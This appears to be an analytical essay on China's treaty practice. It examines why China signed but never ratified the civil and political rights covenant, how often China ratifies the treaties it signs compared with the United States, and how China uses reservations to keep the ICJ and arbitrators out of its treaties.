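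The Chinese government first dropped the word "early", which appears in its *National report submitted in accordance with paragraph 15 (A) of the Annex* (2008) but not in its next report (2013). The Chinese texts of the 2013 report and of the government's *根据人权理事会第 16/21 号决议附件第 5 段提交的国家报告* (2018) use the same clause about reforms, with the word for "judicial" in both. The English versions differ only because the translators wrote "administrative and legislative" reforms in 2013 and "administrative and judicial" ones in 2018.

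In a 2013 letter, Human Rights Watch criticized what it took to be an earlier retreat: the national human rights plan for 2012–2015 had dropped the previous plan's aim of preparing to ratify. But an official human rights document in Beijing Review (June 2012) still included reforms to "prepare the ground for approval", so the aim had not disappeared from official language.

The main change came in the Chinese government's *National report submitted in accordance with Human Rights Council resolutions 5/1* (2023), which never mentions the covenant. The report lists three treaties that China had joined since 2018, two of them on forced labour, and gives a total of 29 human rights instruments, up from 25 in 2008. China had kept joining other human rights treaties but had stopped reporting any progress on this one.

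Other governments raised the covenant anyway, and China's answers depended on how much they asked for. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024) lists their recommendations. China accepted Latvia's recommendation to "consider ratification" and South Korea's to "take steps towards" it. It also accepted Gambia's to continue administrative and judicial reforms for ratification, which is nearly China's own phrase from 2013 and 2018. But it only "noted" calls from ten governments, including Japan, Poland and Greece, to ratify the covenant or speed up ratification. It rejected four more calls that coupled the covenant with a protocol on abolishing the death penalty.

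China had made a similar distinction in 2009. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Time for China to Ratify International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* reports that China accepted several recommendations to ratify but rejected Australia's recommendation to do so as quickly as possible and with minimal reservations.

China has not renounced ratification, but it refuses to set a date. Its 2024 reply also did not define the "relevant conditions", which depend mostly on the Communist Party.

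### Where Chinese law and practice conflict with the covenant

China has made the most progress in criminal justice. Under a system called re-education through labour, the police could send people to camps for years without trial. This was hard to reconcile with the covenant's Article 9, and in 1998 Human Rights Watch listed abolishing the system among the improvements that would show whether China's signature meant anything. China abolished it in 2013. Liu and colleagues report that its cases then went either to the criminal courts or to the police as "administrative" punishments. The police can still impose short administrative detention without trial.

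Other kinds of detention also bypass the courts. Under "residential surveillance at a designated location", the police can hold a suspect for up to six months in a place of their choosing, often without access to a lawyer. In its 2024 replies to the UN Human Rights Council, China called this a "non-custodial measure" and denied that it involved enforced disappearance. By far the largest conflict with Article 9 arose after the labour camps closed, with the detention of Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang's "re-education camps". *Why China Should Unsign the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (Lewis, 2020) puts the number detained at one million or more.

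China's written law on fair trials has moved a long way towards Article 14. Under the Criminal Procedure Law of 1979, defence lawyers could enter a case only at the trial stage and had at most seven days to prepare. The 1996 revision let them see suspects during the police investigation, though the police could choose the time and sit in. The 2012 revision gave lawyers the formal status of defender during the investigation, widened legal aid, adopted rules for excluding illegally obtained evidence and required the police to record interrogations in major cases. Liu and colleagues say torture has become less frequent since then, and think recording may have helped as much as the new evidence rules.

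Liu and colleagues also find that the covenant influenced the 1996 and 2012 revisions but had little influence on the 2018 revision, which introduced plea bargaining to speed up minor cases. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of China* (2018) likewise reported no action toward ratification. None of the revisions made the courts independent of the Party. Lewis points out that many countries struggle to provide independent tribunals, so this gap alone need not have prevented China from ratifying.

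The covenant allows the death penalty for the most serious crimes, so China would not have to abolish it entirely to ratify. China abolished it for 13 non-violent economic crimes in 2011 and for nine more offences in 2015, but kept it for corruption and bribery. Human Rights Watch estimated that China executed 3,000 people in 2012, more than any other country.

Reform has done much less for political rights. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, assembly and association, so the conflict with the covenant comes from other laws and from how officials use them. Prosecutors charge critics with "inciting subversion of state power". The activist Chen Wei received nine years in prison for this offence, and Liu Xianbin received ten. China's standard answer in 2024 was that it protects free speech "in accordance with the law". But Article 19 of the covenant requires restrictions on speech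 to be necessary as well as lawful, and it is hard to defend a law that punishes peaceful criticism of the government as necessary.

Assembly and association follow a similar pattern. A 1989 law requires organisers of a demonstration to get police permission. Chinese citizens can associate for many purposes, and about 890,000 organisations had registered with the state by the end of 2022, but citizens cannot form an independent trade union or an opposition party. CHRD's *Submissions for 4th Universal Periodic Review of China* (2024), from a network of Chinese rights activists, argues that vague wording in the laws on national security, espionage, cybersecurity and foreign NGOs has allowed officials to suppress civil and political rights arbitrarily.

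Article 25 is the hardest for China to satisfy. Chinese voters directly elect only their township and county congresses. China's 2008 report describes eight smaller parties that cooperate with the Communist Party under its leadership. Human Rights Watch's letter reports serious reprisals against people who stood as independents or tried to organise their own parties. Freely contested elections would endanger the Party's rule in a way that abolishing labour camps or admitting lawyers to police stations would not.

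Yet a state can join the covenant without meeting its terms. Vietnam and North Korea, both one-party states, joined in the early 1980s and kept their political systems. China could do the same and put up with a critical report every few years. It already does so for Hong Kong and Macao, where the covenant has continued to apply since Britain and Portugal handed them over. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee recommended repealing Hong Kong's National Security Law. When New Zealand took up that recommendation in the 2024 review, China rejected it, saying that every country has the right to safeguard its own security.

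Ratifying for the mainland would be a bigger step, because it would give more than a billion people a binding text to cite against their government. It would also be very hard to reverse, because the covenant has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal would need the consent of every other party. A leadership that expects to go on breaking the covenant has good reason to avoid a commitment it can't get out of, even if no court would enforce it.

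### The covenant China did ratify

China signed the companion treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in 1997 and ratified it in March 2001. The same leaders and legislature dealt with both covenants, so neither slow procedure nor a general aversion to human rights treaties can explain the difference.

The economic covenant covers matters such as work, health, education and social security, which fit the Chinese government's priorities of subsistence and development. It also lets a state realise most of these rights progressively, as its resources allow, so a poor country with a weak health system can join without being in breach. The civil and political covenant, by contrast, requires a state to respect the rights it lists from the moment the state is bound.

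One provision of the economic covenant did threaten the Party's control. Article 8(1)(a) gives everyone the right to form trade unions and join the one of their choice, but China permits only one union federation, which the Party leads. China dealt with this conflict by declaring, when it ratified the covenant, that it would apply the provision consistently with its constitution and its labour and trade union laws. In 2014 the committee that monitors the covenant urged China to consider withdrawing the declaration, according to *Compilation on China* (2018), a summary by the UN human rights office (OHCHR).

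The same solution would be awkward for the second covenant. Article 22 also includes the right to form trade unions, and China would probably want further reservations on detention, trials, expression, assembly and elections. The law of treaties forbids reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and so many might well be. In 1998 Human Rights Watch worried that China would attach reservations to the most important articles. It also noted that the United States had attached more than any other party. The United States remains a party, so other governments might have protested against China's reservations and then accepted them as well. But China would have had to set out, article by article, which freedoms it would not give its citizens, and it avoids this by not ratifying.

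### Should China take back its signature?

Lewis, an American law professor, argues that other governments should stop asking China to ratify the covenant and instead call on it to withdraw its signature. They cannot remove the signature themselves, but they could issue a joint statement, like the letter that 22 countries sent in June 2019 about the detentions in Xinjiang.

Lewis argues that a signatory must show at least some good faith toward a treaty, and that China's repression violates the covenant's core protections so severely that its signature no longer expresses a real intention to be bound. She also considers the repeated calls to ratify futile. In her view, calling on China to withdraw its signature would openly condemn the leadership while supporting the Chinese citizens who took the covenant seriously. Withdrawal would also keep China out of the covenant's monitoring system,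 where she fears it would weaken the rules from within. She wants governments to act before China ratifies because withdrawal would be nearly impossible afterwards, whereas China could always sign again if its politics changed.

The legal premise is open to doubt. On the narrow reading of the interim obligation, jailing critics does not clearly breach it, because China could still comply later. Lewis acknowledges that scholars disagree about what the obligation requires. But her political argument can hold even without a breach, because a lawful signature may still be misleading.

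The best reason to leave the signature in place is that Chinese citizens have used it. In February 2013 more than 120 scholars, lawyers and journalists petitioned the legislature to ratify. They admitted that China fell well short of international standards, but wrote that "now is the best time for our country to ratify the treaty" (Yu, in *Petition urges NPC to ratify human rights treaty in China*). Nearly 100 Shanghai residents sent a similar letter that July. Even a research centre at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked the government to create conditions for early ratification, in a submission summarised by OHCHR (2013). By citing a treaty their government has signed, people can present themselves as holding it to its word, which is less dangerous than demanding political change in their own name.

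The petitioners were not protected for long. Chinese courts later convicted two of the best known, the lawyers Pu Zhiqiang and Xu Zhiyong, and sentenced Xu to 14 years in prison in 2023. Lewis is right that the signature has lost much of its value to reformers inside China.

The signature helps reformers less than it once did, but it does them no harm. If China withdrew it, reformers could no longer quote it as a promise, and China would be free of even the small duty it has as a signatory. Foreign governments would gain little beyond a chance to condemn China's record, and the 22 countries did that in 2019 without asking China to withdraw from anything.

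## How often does China ratify what it signs?

China ratifies most of the treaties it signs. By December 2026, it had ratified 18 of 25 major multilateral treaties it had signed since 1980, a median of two years after signing. The seven unratified treaties include the test ban and the covenant on civil and political rights. Four of the other five deal with commercial law or lawsuits against foreign states, and the last, on cybercrime, is barely a year old.

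On its own, this record makes China look more willing to bind itself than it is, because it covers only the treaties China has signed. China has also stayed out of several treaties that would have restricted its armed forces or let outsiders examine how it treats its citizens.

### Twenty-five signatures

The 25 treaties are open to states in every region. "Ratified" here includes approval and acceptance, which have the same legal effect. The 25 exclude treaties that China joined by accession.

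The table probably understates China's overall ratification rate. It includes some obscure treaties because China signed and never ratified them, but only the better-known treaties that China did ratify. A complete count would add dozens of ratifications and a few more unratified signatures on technical subjects such as trademarks.

Published treaty lists can mistake signature for ratification. The University of Macau's *Multilateral Treaties* (2021), which lists China's treaties alongside those of the United States, has a column for the date of accession or entry into force. For the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it gives 24 September 1996 for both countries, which is the day they signed. Counting the entries in this column as ratifications would overstate the ratification rate.

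| Field | Treaty | China signed | China ratified | Months between | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | Certain conventional weapons | Sep 1981 | Apr 1982 | 7 | Ratified 1995 |
| | Chemical weapons | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 51 | Ratified 1997 |
| | Nuclear test ban | Sep 1996 | No | – | Signed only |
| Climate, sea and environment | Law of the sea | Dec 1982 | Jun 1996 | 162 | Not signed |
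| | Climate change (framework convention) | Jun 1992 | Jan 1993 | 7 | Ratified 1992 |
| | Biological diversity | Jun 1992 | Jan 1993 | 7 | Signed only |
| | Mercury (Minamata) | Oct 2013 | Aug 2016 | 34 | Ratified 2013 |
| | Paris Agreement | Apr 2016 | Sep 2016 | 5 | Ratified 2016, since left |
| | High seas biodiversity | Sep 2023 | Dec 2025 | 27 | Signed only |
| Crime | Transnational organised crime | Dec 2000 | Sep 2003 | 33 | Ratified 2005 |
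| | Firearms protocol | Dec 2002 | Dec 2023 | 252 | Not signed |
| | Corruption | Dec 2003 | Jan 2006 | 25 | Ratified 2006 |
| | Cybercrime | Oct 2025 | No | – | Not signed |
| Human rights | Discrimination against women | Jul 1980 | Nov 1980 | 4 | Signed only |
| | Torture | Dec 1986 | Oct 1988 | 22 | Ratified 1994 |
| | Rights of the child | Aug 1990 | Mar 1992 | 19 | Signed only |
| | Economic and social rights | Oct 1997 | Mar 2001 | 41 | Signed only |
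| | Civil and political rights | Oct 1998 | No | – | Ratified 1992 |
| | Disability | Mar 2007 | Aug 2008 | 17 | Signed only |
| Health | Tobacco control | Nov 2003 | Oct 2005 | 23 | Signed only |
| Private law and state immunity | International sale of goods | Sep 1981 | Dec 1986 | 63 | Ratified 1986 |
| | State immunity | Sep 2005 | No | – | Not signed |
| | Electronic contracts | Jul 2006 | No | – | Not signed |
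| | Choice of court agreements | Sep 2017 | No | – | Signed only |
| | Mediated settlements | Aug 2019 | No | – | Signed only |

### Working out the rate

China has ratified 18 of the 25 signed treaties counted here, or 72 per cent. That figure counts the UN cybercrime convention as a failure, which is premature because many countries were still signing it a year after it opened in Hanoi. Zagaris (2025), in *Seventy Countries Sign the UN Cybercrime Convention*, names China among the states that signed at the opening. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists nineteen new signatures from June to September 2026 and no Chinese ratification. Without the convention, the share is 18 out of 24, or 75 per cent.

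Excluding every recent signature would be the opposite mistake, because it would also leave out treaties China has already ratified. China signed the agreement on high seas biodiversity the day it opened for signature in September 2023 and deposited its ratification in December 2025, according to The Star's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification of agreement* (2025).

A fairer method gives each treaty the same amount of time. China signed 23 of the 25 at least five years ago and ratified 14 of them within five years, or 61 per cent. It signed 21 at least ten years ago and ratified 15 of those within ten years, or 71 per cent. The share ratified therefore rises quickly in the first few years and slowly after that.

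China later ratified two of the six treaties that it had still not ratified ten years after signing. It ratified the law of the sea convention after thirteen and a half years, and the firearms protocol, which requires states to mark guns and control their manufacture and export, after 21. An older list of arms control treaties from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows the protocol as signed only, and as late as 2022 a reader could reasonably have concluded that China would never ratify it. But China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights 28 years ago and the test ban treaty 30 years ago, and has ratified neither. Both have gone unratified for longer than any treaty in the table that China went on to ratify.

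The median delay among the 18 ratified treaties is 24 months, but this figure also makes China look quicker than it is, because it leaves out the treaties China has yet to ratify. Ranking the six older unratified treaties as the slowest raises the median for all 24 to just under three years. China signed all six longer ago than that, so ratifying them now would not lower the median.

There are so few treaties that each one changes the share by about four percentage points, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of three in four.

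### Where China stops at the signature

China has ratified all six of the treaties on climate, the sea and the environment, so the seven exceptions are all in other areas. IndexMundi's *China Environment* reproduces a longer list with a similar pattern. It shows China as a party to 19 environmental agreements, with only the test ban, which the list classes as environmental, left unratified.

China ratifies least often in private law and state immunity, where it has ratified one of the five treaties it has signed. None of the other four threatens the Communist Party's rule. The convention on choice of court agreements requires courts to respect a contract clause that names the court for any dispute, and to enforce that court's judgment. The convention on mediated settlements sets similar rules for agreements that companies reach through a mediator. Joining either would require Chinese courts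 to enforce more foreign judgments or settlements. The government may want to prepare the courts first, or it may consider the treaties a low priority.

China has signed but not ratified the state immunity convention, which sets out when one country's courts may hear a case against another country. In 2009, the Chinese Foreign Ministry explained the signature to a Hong Kong court that was hearing a lawsuit over debts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The ministry said China had signed to support international coordination on the subject. It argued that without ratification, the convention did not bind China and could not be taken as a guide to China's position, which was that foreign states could not be sued at all. China changed that position in 2023 by passing a law that, much like the convention, allows some commercial suits against foreign states, but it did not ratify the convention.

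Other governments have also been slow to ratify. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* lists 25 parties, five fewer than the convention needs to enter into force, and Britain, India and Russia as signatories that have not ratified it.

**Limits on weapons.** Only three of the 25 treaties restrict weapons directly, and China has ratified two of them. The foreign ministry's list also includes two sets of protocols to regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, one for the South Pacific (signed in 1987) and one for Africa (signed in 1996). China ratified each within two years, and including them would bring the count to four out of five. But these protocols required little change from China. They mainly commit nuclear powers not to use or test nuclear weapons in those regions, and China already had a policy of no first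 use and tested its weapons at home.

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention despite disliking its "challenge" inspections. The treaty bans a whole class of weapons, and these inspections let one party demand that inspectors visit a site in another at short notice. When it ratified, China declared that it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse of verification that endangered its sovereignty and security, according to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database. It had attached a very similar warning when it signed the test ban seven months earlier. Distrust of inspectors is therefore not enough to stop China from ratifying an arms control treaty.

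Two differences help to explain why one treaty succeeded and the other did not. First, China stood to gain from the chemical weapons ban, which obliges a state that abandoned such weapons on another's territory to destroy them. Japan had left large numbers in China during the Second World War, and China raised the matter both when it signed and when it ratified. Second, any 65 ratifications were enough to bring the convention into force, so no great power could delay it. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that stay out. China and the United States both ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect, and Russia followed in November.

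China also ratified the organised crime convention six days before it took effect, and the high seas agreement in the last weeks before it did. These are only three cases, and China ratified the climate and biodiversity conventions long before they took effect. Still, a date that China cannot postpone seems to prompt it to ratify, and the test ban treaty has never had such a date.

**Limits on political control.** The result depends almost entirely on which treaties count. If every human rights treaty counts, China has ratified five out of six. *China Ratification History*, a chart of the main UN human rights treaties and their protocols, marks only the covenant on civil and political rights as signed but not ratified. But the other five do little to limit the Party's monopoly on power, apart from the trade union clause, which China neutralised with a declaration. If only treaties that protect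 political opposition count, China has ratified none out of one, which is too few to give a rate.

### The same treaties in the United States

The United States has signed 20 of the 25 treaties and ratified ten of those 20.

China has ratified nine treaties in the table that the United States has not, including those on the law of the sea, biodiversity, children's rights and tobacco. The United States has ratified only one that China has not, the covenant on civil and political rights. For the nine treaties that both countries have ratified, the median delay was 25 months for China and 51 months for the United States.

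This comparison favours China because the table includes only treaties that China signed. A list based on American signatures would include treaties that China avoided, such as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the United States ratified within months. But the gap in the table is still wide, which weakens any argument that leaving signed treaties unratified is peculiar to China.

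American ratification is also less permanent than the table suggests. The United States joined the Paris Agreement on the same day as China, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. China has not withdrawn from any of its 18 treaties in the table. Neither country's list of ratifications is a reliable guide to its behaviour. The United States, for example, follows much of the law of the sea convention but is not one of its 172 parties (UN Treaty Collection, *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation*, 2026).

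### What research on delay has found

Political scientists have studied ratification delays across many countries, mostly with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. It treats an unratified treaty as still pending, so a recent signature does not count as a failure to ratify.

In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2013) examined a large sample of bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies that invest abroad, and found that ratification took longer where domestic institutions placed tighter constraints on the executive. This fits the American record well, since treaties there need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States joined the Minamata Convention and the Paris Agreement quickly because the president accepted them without a Senate vote.

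The same finding makes China's longest delays harder to excuse, because the Party controls the legislature, so deadlock is an unlikely reason for them. Preparing new laws can take years, but it probably doesn't take thirty. However, investment treaties are far less contentious than arms control or human rights treaties, so the causes of delay may differ.

Simmons (2009) used similar methods to study human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She calls governments "false negatives" if they broadly share a treaty's values but fail to ratify it, often because of their domestic institutions, and "false positives" if they ratify it with no real intention of complying. The United States is a standard example of a false negative.

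China's practice is too far from the covenant's text for it to be a false negative, and it is not a false positive because it has gone 28 years without ratifying. This restraint suggests that China's leaders expect ratification to cause them some difficulty. That is mildly encouraging about the treaties China does ratify, because it implies that the decision is a serious one, but it is discouraging about any treaty whose terms the leaders think they would break.

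### The treaties China never signed

A ratification rate covers only the treaties a government has chosen to sign. If China signs mainly treaties it expects it can accept, a high rate is unsurprising.

China's record on arms control looks weaker when the count includes treaties it did not sign. It ratified two of the three arms treaties in the table. Four other prominent global treaties since 1980 have restricted weapons or trade in them: the ban on anti-personnel landmines (1997), the ban on cluster munitions (2008), the Arms Trade Treaty (2013) and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017). China signed none of these four, though it later joined the Arms Trade Treaty by accession, so it has joined three of the seven treaties overall.

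Each of the three treaties China did not join would have required it to give up weapons it holds. The United States, Russia and India have not joined any of them either, so China's absence looks more like normal behavior for a large military power than a special aversion to treaties.

The Rome Statute is a different kind of treaty because it exposes individuals to prosecution by the International Criminal Court. China was one of seven states that voted against it in 1998, and it never signed. The United States also voted against it, then signed it and later disowned its signature. A count of unratified signatures would therefore include the United States but not China, although both governments rejected the court.

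China is similarly selective with human rights treaties. It belongs to six of the UN's nine core treaties, according to Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China*, and has signed but not ratified a seventh, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It never signed the other two, on migrant workers and on enforced disappearance. The treaties and their protocols include nine procedures that let individuals complain to an expert committee. The UN Human Rights Council's *Tables for UN Compilation on China* (2018) show that China had accepted none of these procedures, nor the protocol that lets international experts visit prisons. The United States has not accepted any of the complaint procedures either.

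Labour treaties offer a cleaner test because members of the International Labour Organization ratify its conventions without signing them first, so no government can use a signature to hide a refusal to ratify. By 2018 China had ratified four of the eight conventions that the organisation then called fundamental, covering equal pay, discrimination and child labour. It has since ratified the two on forced labour. It has not ratified the two that protect the rights to form independent unions and bargain collectively, which could weaken the Party's control of organised workers. The United States has ratified only two of the eight, so the total alone would again make China look like the more willing partner.

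China sometimes joins treaties it first declined to sign. It abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. The journalist Wu reported that China's legislature voted to join seven years later, when President Trump had vowed to pull the United States out. The United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Chinese foreign ministry's older list contains eight more treaties that China joined by accession between 1983 and 2005, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined 24 years after other states began signing. Especially in arms control, China has often let other states write and test a treaty before deciding that joining was worthwhile.

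## How does China keep courts and arbitrators out of its treaties?

China keeps courts and arbitrators out by withholding its consent in advance. The People's Republic has never accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction under the Optional Clause. When it joins a treaty whose dispute settlement clause would let other parties sue it, it nearly always opts out of that clause. The law permits this, and many other governments do it occasionally.

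### The acceptance that Beijing disowned

The Republic of China, whose government then ruled from Nanjing, accepted the court's jurisdiction on 26 October 1946 by depositing a declaration under the Optional Clause. That government lost the civil war three years later and withdrew to Taiwan, but it held China's seat at the UN until October 1971. On 5 December 1972 the UN Secretary-General received a communication in which the People's Republic said it did not recognise the 1946 statement "made by the defunct Chinese government", according to a note in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*.

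Beijing could have ended the declaration by giving notice, as other governments have done. Instead, it refused to recognise the declaration, treating it as never having bound the People's Republic. The refusal was partly about who represented China. When the People's Republic joined the Genocide Convention in 1983, it likewise called Taiwan's 1951 ratification "illegal and therefore null and void". But Beijing has had 54 years to make its own declaration and has not done so.

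Most states have not accepted the Optional Clause either. By mid-2024, 74 had a declaration in force, and Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France ended its acceptance in January 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States ended its acceptance in October 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting rebels there. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made a declaration.

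In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, including China, for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. Britain, India and Pakistan had to answer because they, like the Marshall Islands, had made declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction under the Optional Clause. The Marshall Islands could only invite the other six to consent. Vermeer and Akande explain that, under a 1978 court rule, such an application does not go on the court's list of cases until the respondent agrees. By December 2019 only two cases had started that way since the rule took effect. China did not agree, so there was never a case against it.

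The three states that had to answer won in October 2016, when the court held that they had no legal dispute with the Marshall Islands at the time it sued. In Britain's case, the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. A few months later, Britain changed its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers, including China, also consent to the court's jurisdiction.

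### Refusals in twelve treaties

Ma Xinmin, a lawyer in the Chinese foreign ministry, wrote in 2012 that China enters reservations "without exception" against compulsory dispute settlement in multilateral conventions. Ma later became head of the ministry's treaty and law department, so his account carries more weight than one official's private impression.

His claim holds for all twelve of the treaties below, most of them deposited with the UN.

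| Treaty | China joined | Clause it excluded | Where the clause leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against women | Nov 1980 | Article 29(1) | Arbitration, then the ICJ |
| Racial discrimination | Dec 1981 | Article 22 | ICJ |
| Genocide | Apr 1983 | Article IX | ICJ |
| Torture | Oct 1988 | Article 30(1) | Arbitration, then the ICJ |
| Protection of nuclear material | Jan 1989 | Article 17(2) | Arbitration or the ICJ |
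| Drug trafficking | Oct 1989 | Article 32(2) and (3) | ICJ |
| Law of treaties | Sep 1997 | Article 66 | ICJ or conciliation |
| Terrorist bombings | Nov 2001 | Article 20(1) | Arbitration, then the ICJ |
| Organised crime | Sep 2003 | Article 35(2) | Arbitration, then the ICJ |
| Corruption | Jan 2006 | Article 66(2) | Arbitration, then the ICJ |
| Terrorist financing | Apr 2006 | Article 24(1) | Arbitration, then the ICJ |
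| Nuclear terrorism | Nov 2010 | Article 23(1) | Arbitration, then the ICJ |

The wording of China's opt-outs hardly changed in thirty years. In the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings*, China says in one sentence that it joins and "does not consider itself bound" by the clause. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* reproduces China's statement from nine years later, which uses the same formula. China gives no reasons in either statement. Cuba, which opted out of the same two clauses, explained that states should settle such disputes through amicable negotiation.

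The exclusion is part of the domestic decision to ratify. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the corruption convention on 27 October 2005 and declared in the same resolution that China would not be bound by Article 66(2), according to CECC's *NPCSC Decision on Ratifying the "UN Convention on Corruption"* (2005). Diplomats could not later negotiate away the exclusion without going back to the legislature.

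China has also made sure that its reservations cover Hong Kong and Macao. It extended its torture convention reservations to both territories when Britain and Portugal handed them over, and its genocide convention reservation to Macao in 1999. As late as April 2018, it notified the depositary that its exclusion in the nuclear material convention would also apply to Macao, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

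In two of the twelve treaties, China refused more than courts and arbitrators. One is the Convention against Torture, under which a committee of experts may open a confidential inquiry on its own initiative if it receives reliable information that a state practises torture systematically (Article 20). China rejected this power in a reservation, as the treaty allows (*China CAT Reservations and Declarations*), but it did accept the duty to report regularly to the same committee.

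The other is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 66 sends disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override, to the ICJ. Most other disputes about whether a treaty is valid or has ended go to a conciliation commission, which can only recommend a solution. China excluded the whole article, including conciliation, so it seems to object to some procedures that others can start without its agreement, even when the outcome would not bind it.

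### What a reservation removes

The stakes are clearest in the Genocide Convention. Article IX lets any party take another to the ICJ over the convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment, including a claim that a state is itself responsible for genocide. On 18 April 1983 China declared that it "does not consider itself bound by article IX of the said Convention", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide*.

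The declaration leaves China's duties under the Genocide Convention intact and removes only the right of other countries to sue China under it, and of China to sue them. In January 2021 the United States said that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which China denies. No government could take that accusation to the ICJ under the convention unless China agreed.

Myanmar did not exclude Article IX when it joined in 1956, though it made reservations to Articles VI and VIII, on criminal trials and on appeals to UN bodies. In November 2019 The Gambia sued it over the treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The Gambia is in West Africa and had suffered no injury itself, but in 2022 the court held that any party may enforce the convention. A state that accepts Article IX can therefore be sued by any other state that has accepted it.

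States can still put pressure on China in other ways, though none of them leads to a judgment that China is legally bound to obey. They can raise the matter in UN bodies, and the General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which requires no state's consent but is not binding.

### The exceptions

"Without exception" is a slight exaggeration. Julian Ku, an American law professor, examined China's record and found two treaties in which it had not opted out of a clause that can send disputes to the ICJ: the conventions on civil aviation and on investment disputes.

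The civil aviation convention dates from 1944, and Beijing recognised it in 1974. If negotiation fails, any state in a dispute may ask the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, for a decision. The losing side can appeal to the ICJ or to a tribunal the parties agree on. In May 2025, for example, the Council found that Russia had breached the convention when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, and Russia appealed to the ICJ that September.

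The investment convention mainly concerns claims by companies against governments. But under Article 64, if two governments have a dispute about the convention itself, either can take it to the ICJ. China ratified the convention in 1993 without excluding that article. Its exposure to such cases is small, because governments have had almost no disputes of that kind.

Ku's list should include at least one more treaty, the constitution of the World Health Organization. China is bound by Article 75, which refers unresolved disputes about the constitution's interpretation or application to the ICJ. In 2020 several international lawyers suggested using the article against China over its early handling of Covid-19, but no government tried.

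Two of these three treaties are the 1940s founding charters of organisations that China wanted to belong to. Beijing took over an existing membership in the early 1970s and did not reopen the terms, so these treaties are weak evidence that China will knowingly accept a court in a new treaty. The investment convention is better evidence because China chose to join it in the 1990s, though the clause it accepted was unlikely to matter.

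The UN cybercrime convention will be the next test. Russia proposed it, China supported it early, and the negotiators took the dispute settlement clause almost word for word from the corruption convention. Article 63(2) provides for arbitration and then the ICJ, as the torture convention does, and Article 63(3) lets a state exclude this by a declaration when it signs or ratifies. China has signed but not ratified, so it can still make this declaration. If it follows its practice on organised crime and corruption, its legislature will write the exclusion into the decision to ratify. Ratifying without one would be a change, because China excluded the court's jurisdiction under all three of the earlier UN treaties on crime and drug trafficking in the table.

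### Why the reservations are valid

Nine of the twelve treaties expressly let a party opt out of compulsory dispute settlement, so no other party needs to accept China's statement. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no objection to China's declarations on nuclear terrorism or on the *United Nations Convention against corruption*.

Under the convention on racial discrimination, a reservation fails as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object. The Secretary-General circulated China's reservation on 13 January 1982, according to *China CERD Reservations and Declarations*. No state objected within the ninety days allowed, so the reservation stood.

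The Genocide Convention has no provision on reservations, and states began disputing what that meant soon after the treaty was adopted. The Soviet Union and its allies made reservations excluding Article IX when they signed in 1949. Several governments objected, and the Secretary-General did not know whether to count the reserving states as parties. The General Assembly put the question to the ICJ in abstract terms.

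The court answered in May 1951 that the convention's silence on reservations did not prohibit them. A state could make a reservation without the consent of every other party, provided the reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. Each government that objected would decide for itself whether to treat the reserving state as a party. The court accepted this untidy result because it wanted as many states as possible to join.

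Four judges dissented jointly, including Hsu Mo, a Chinese judge who served when Taiwan's government held China's seat. They preferred the older rule that every party must consent to a reservation. China joined with its reservation in 1983, and Britain objected four months later. Under the older rule, that objection would have prevented China from joining on those terms. Instead it had no effect, because Britain still treated China as a party.

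The 1951 opinion supplied a test but did not apply it to Article IX. Higgins, Kooijmans and colleagues (2006) trace how the court came to do so in stages in *Joint Separate Opinion by Judges Higgins, Kooijmans, Elaraby, Owada and Simma*. In 1999 Yugoslavia sued NATO members over the bombing campaign in Kosovo. The court dismissed the cases against Spain and the United States because both had entered reservations to Article IX and Yugoslavia had not objected. Yugoslavia did not argue that the reservations were incompatible with the convention, so the judges did not address that question.

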